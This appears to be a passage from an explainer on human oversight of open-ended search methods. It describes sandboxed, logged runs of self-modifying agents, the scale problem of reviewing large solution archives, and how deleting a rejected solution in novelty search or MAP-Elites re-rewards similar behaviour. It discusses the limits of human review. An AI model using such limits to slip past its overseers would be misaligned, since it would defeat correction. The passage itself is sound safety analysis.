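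People can also review what the search keeps. Zhang and colleagues ran their agents in isolated environments with time limits and recorded every code change, so they could trace an agent's ancestry and undo modifications. They found no harmful behaviour. But a run produced only 80 new agents, few enough for people to inspect. At one minute per solution, reviewing an archive of 10,000 would take about 167 hours, and reviewing all 1.28 million solutions AURORA tested in its maze would take about ten years of full-time work. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training a model of human preferences to help reviewers cover more solutions. They cite an experiment in which human input made novelty search more efficient, but the experiment didn't test whether the results were safer.

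The moving score also affects what reviewers should do with a solution they reject. In novelty search, deleting it from the archive makes similar solutions novel again. Suppose the archive holds robots that stop at 0 and 6, k is 1, and a reviewer finds that the robot at 6 damages the floor. While that robot is in the archive, a new robot at 5 scores 1. If the reviewer deletes it, the new robot scores 5, which steers the search back towards the rejected behaviour. In MAP-Elites, deleting an elite empties its cell, so the next robot of that type enters however badly it performs. It is safer to keep the rejected solution in the record, where it still lowers the scores around it or holds its cell, but bar it from having offspring.
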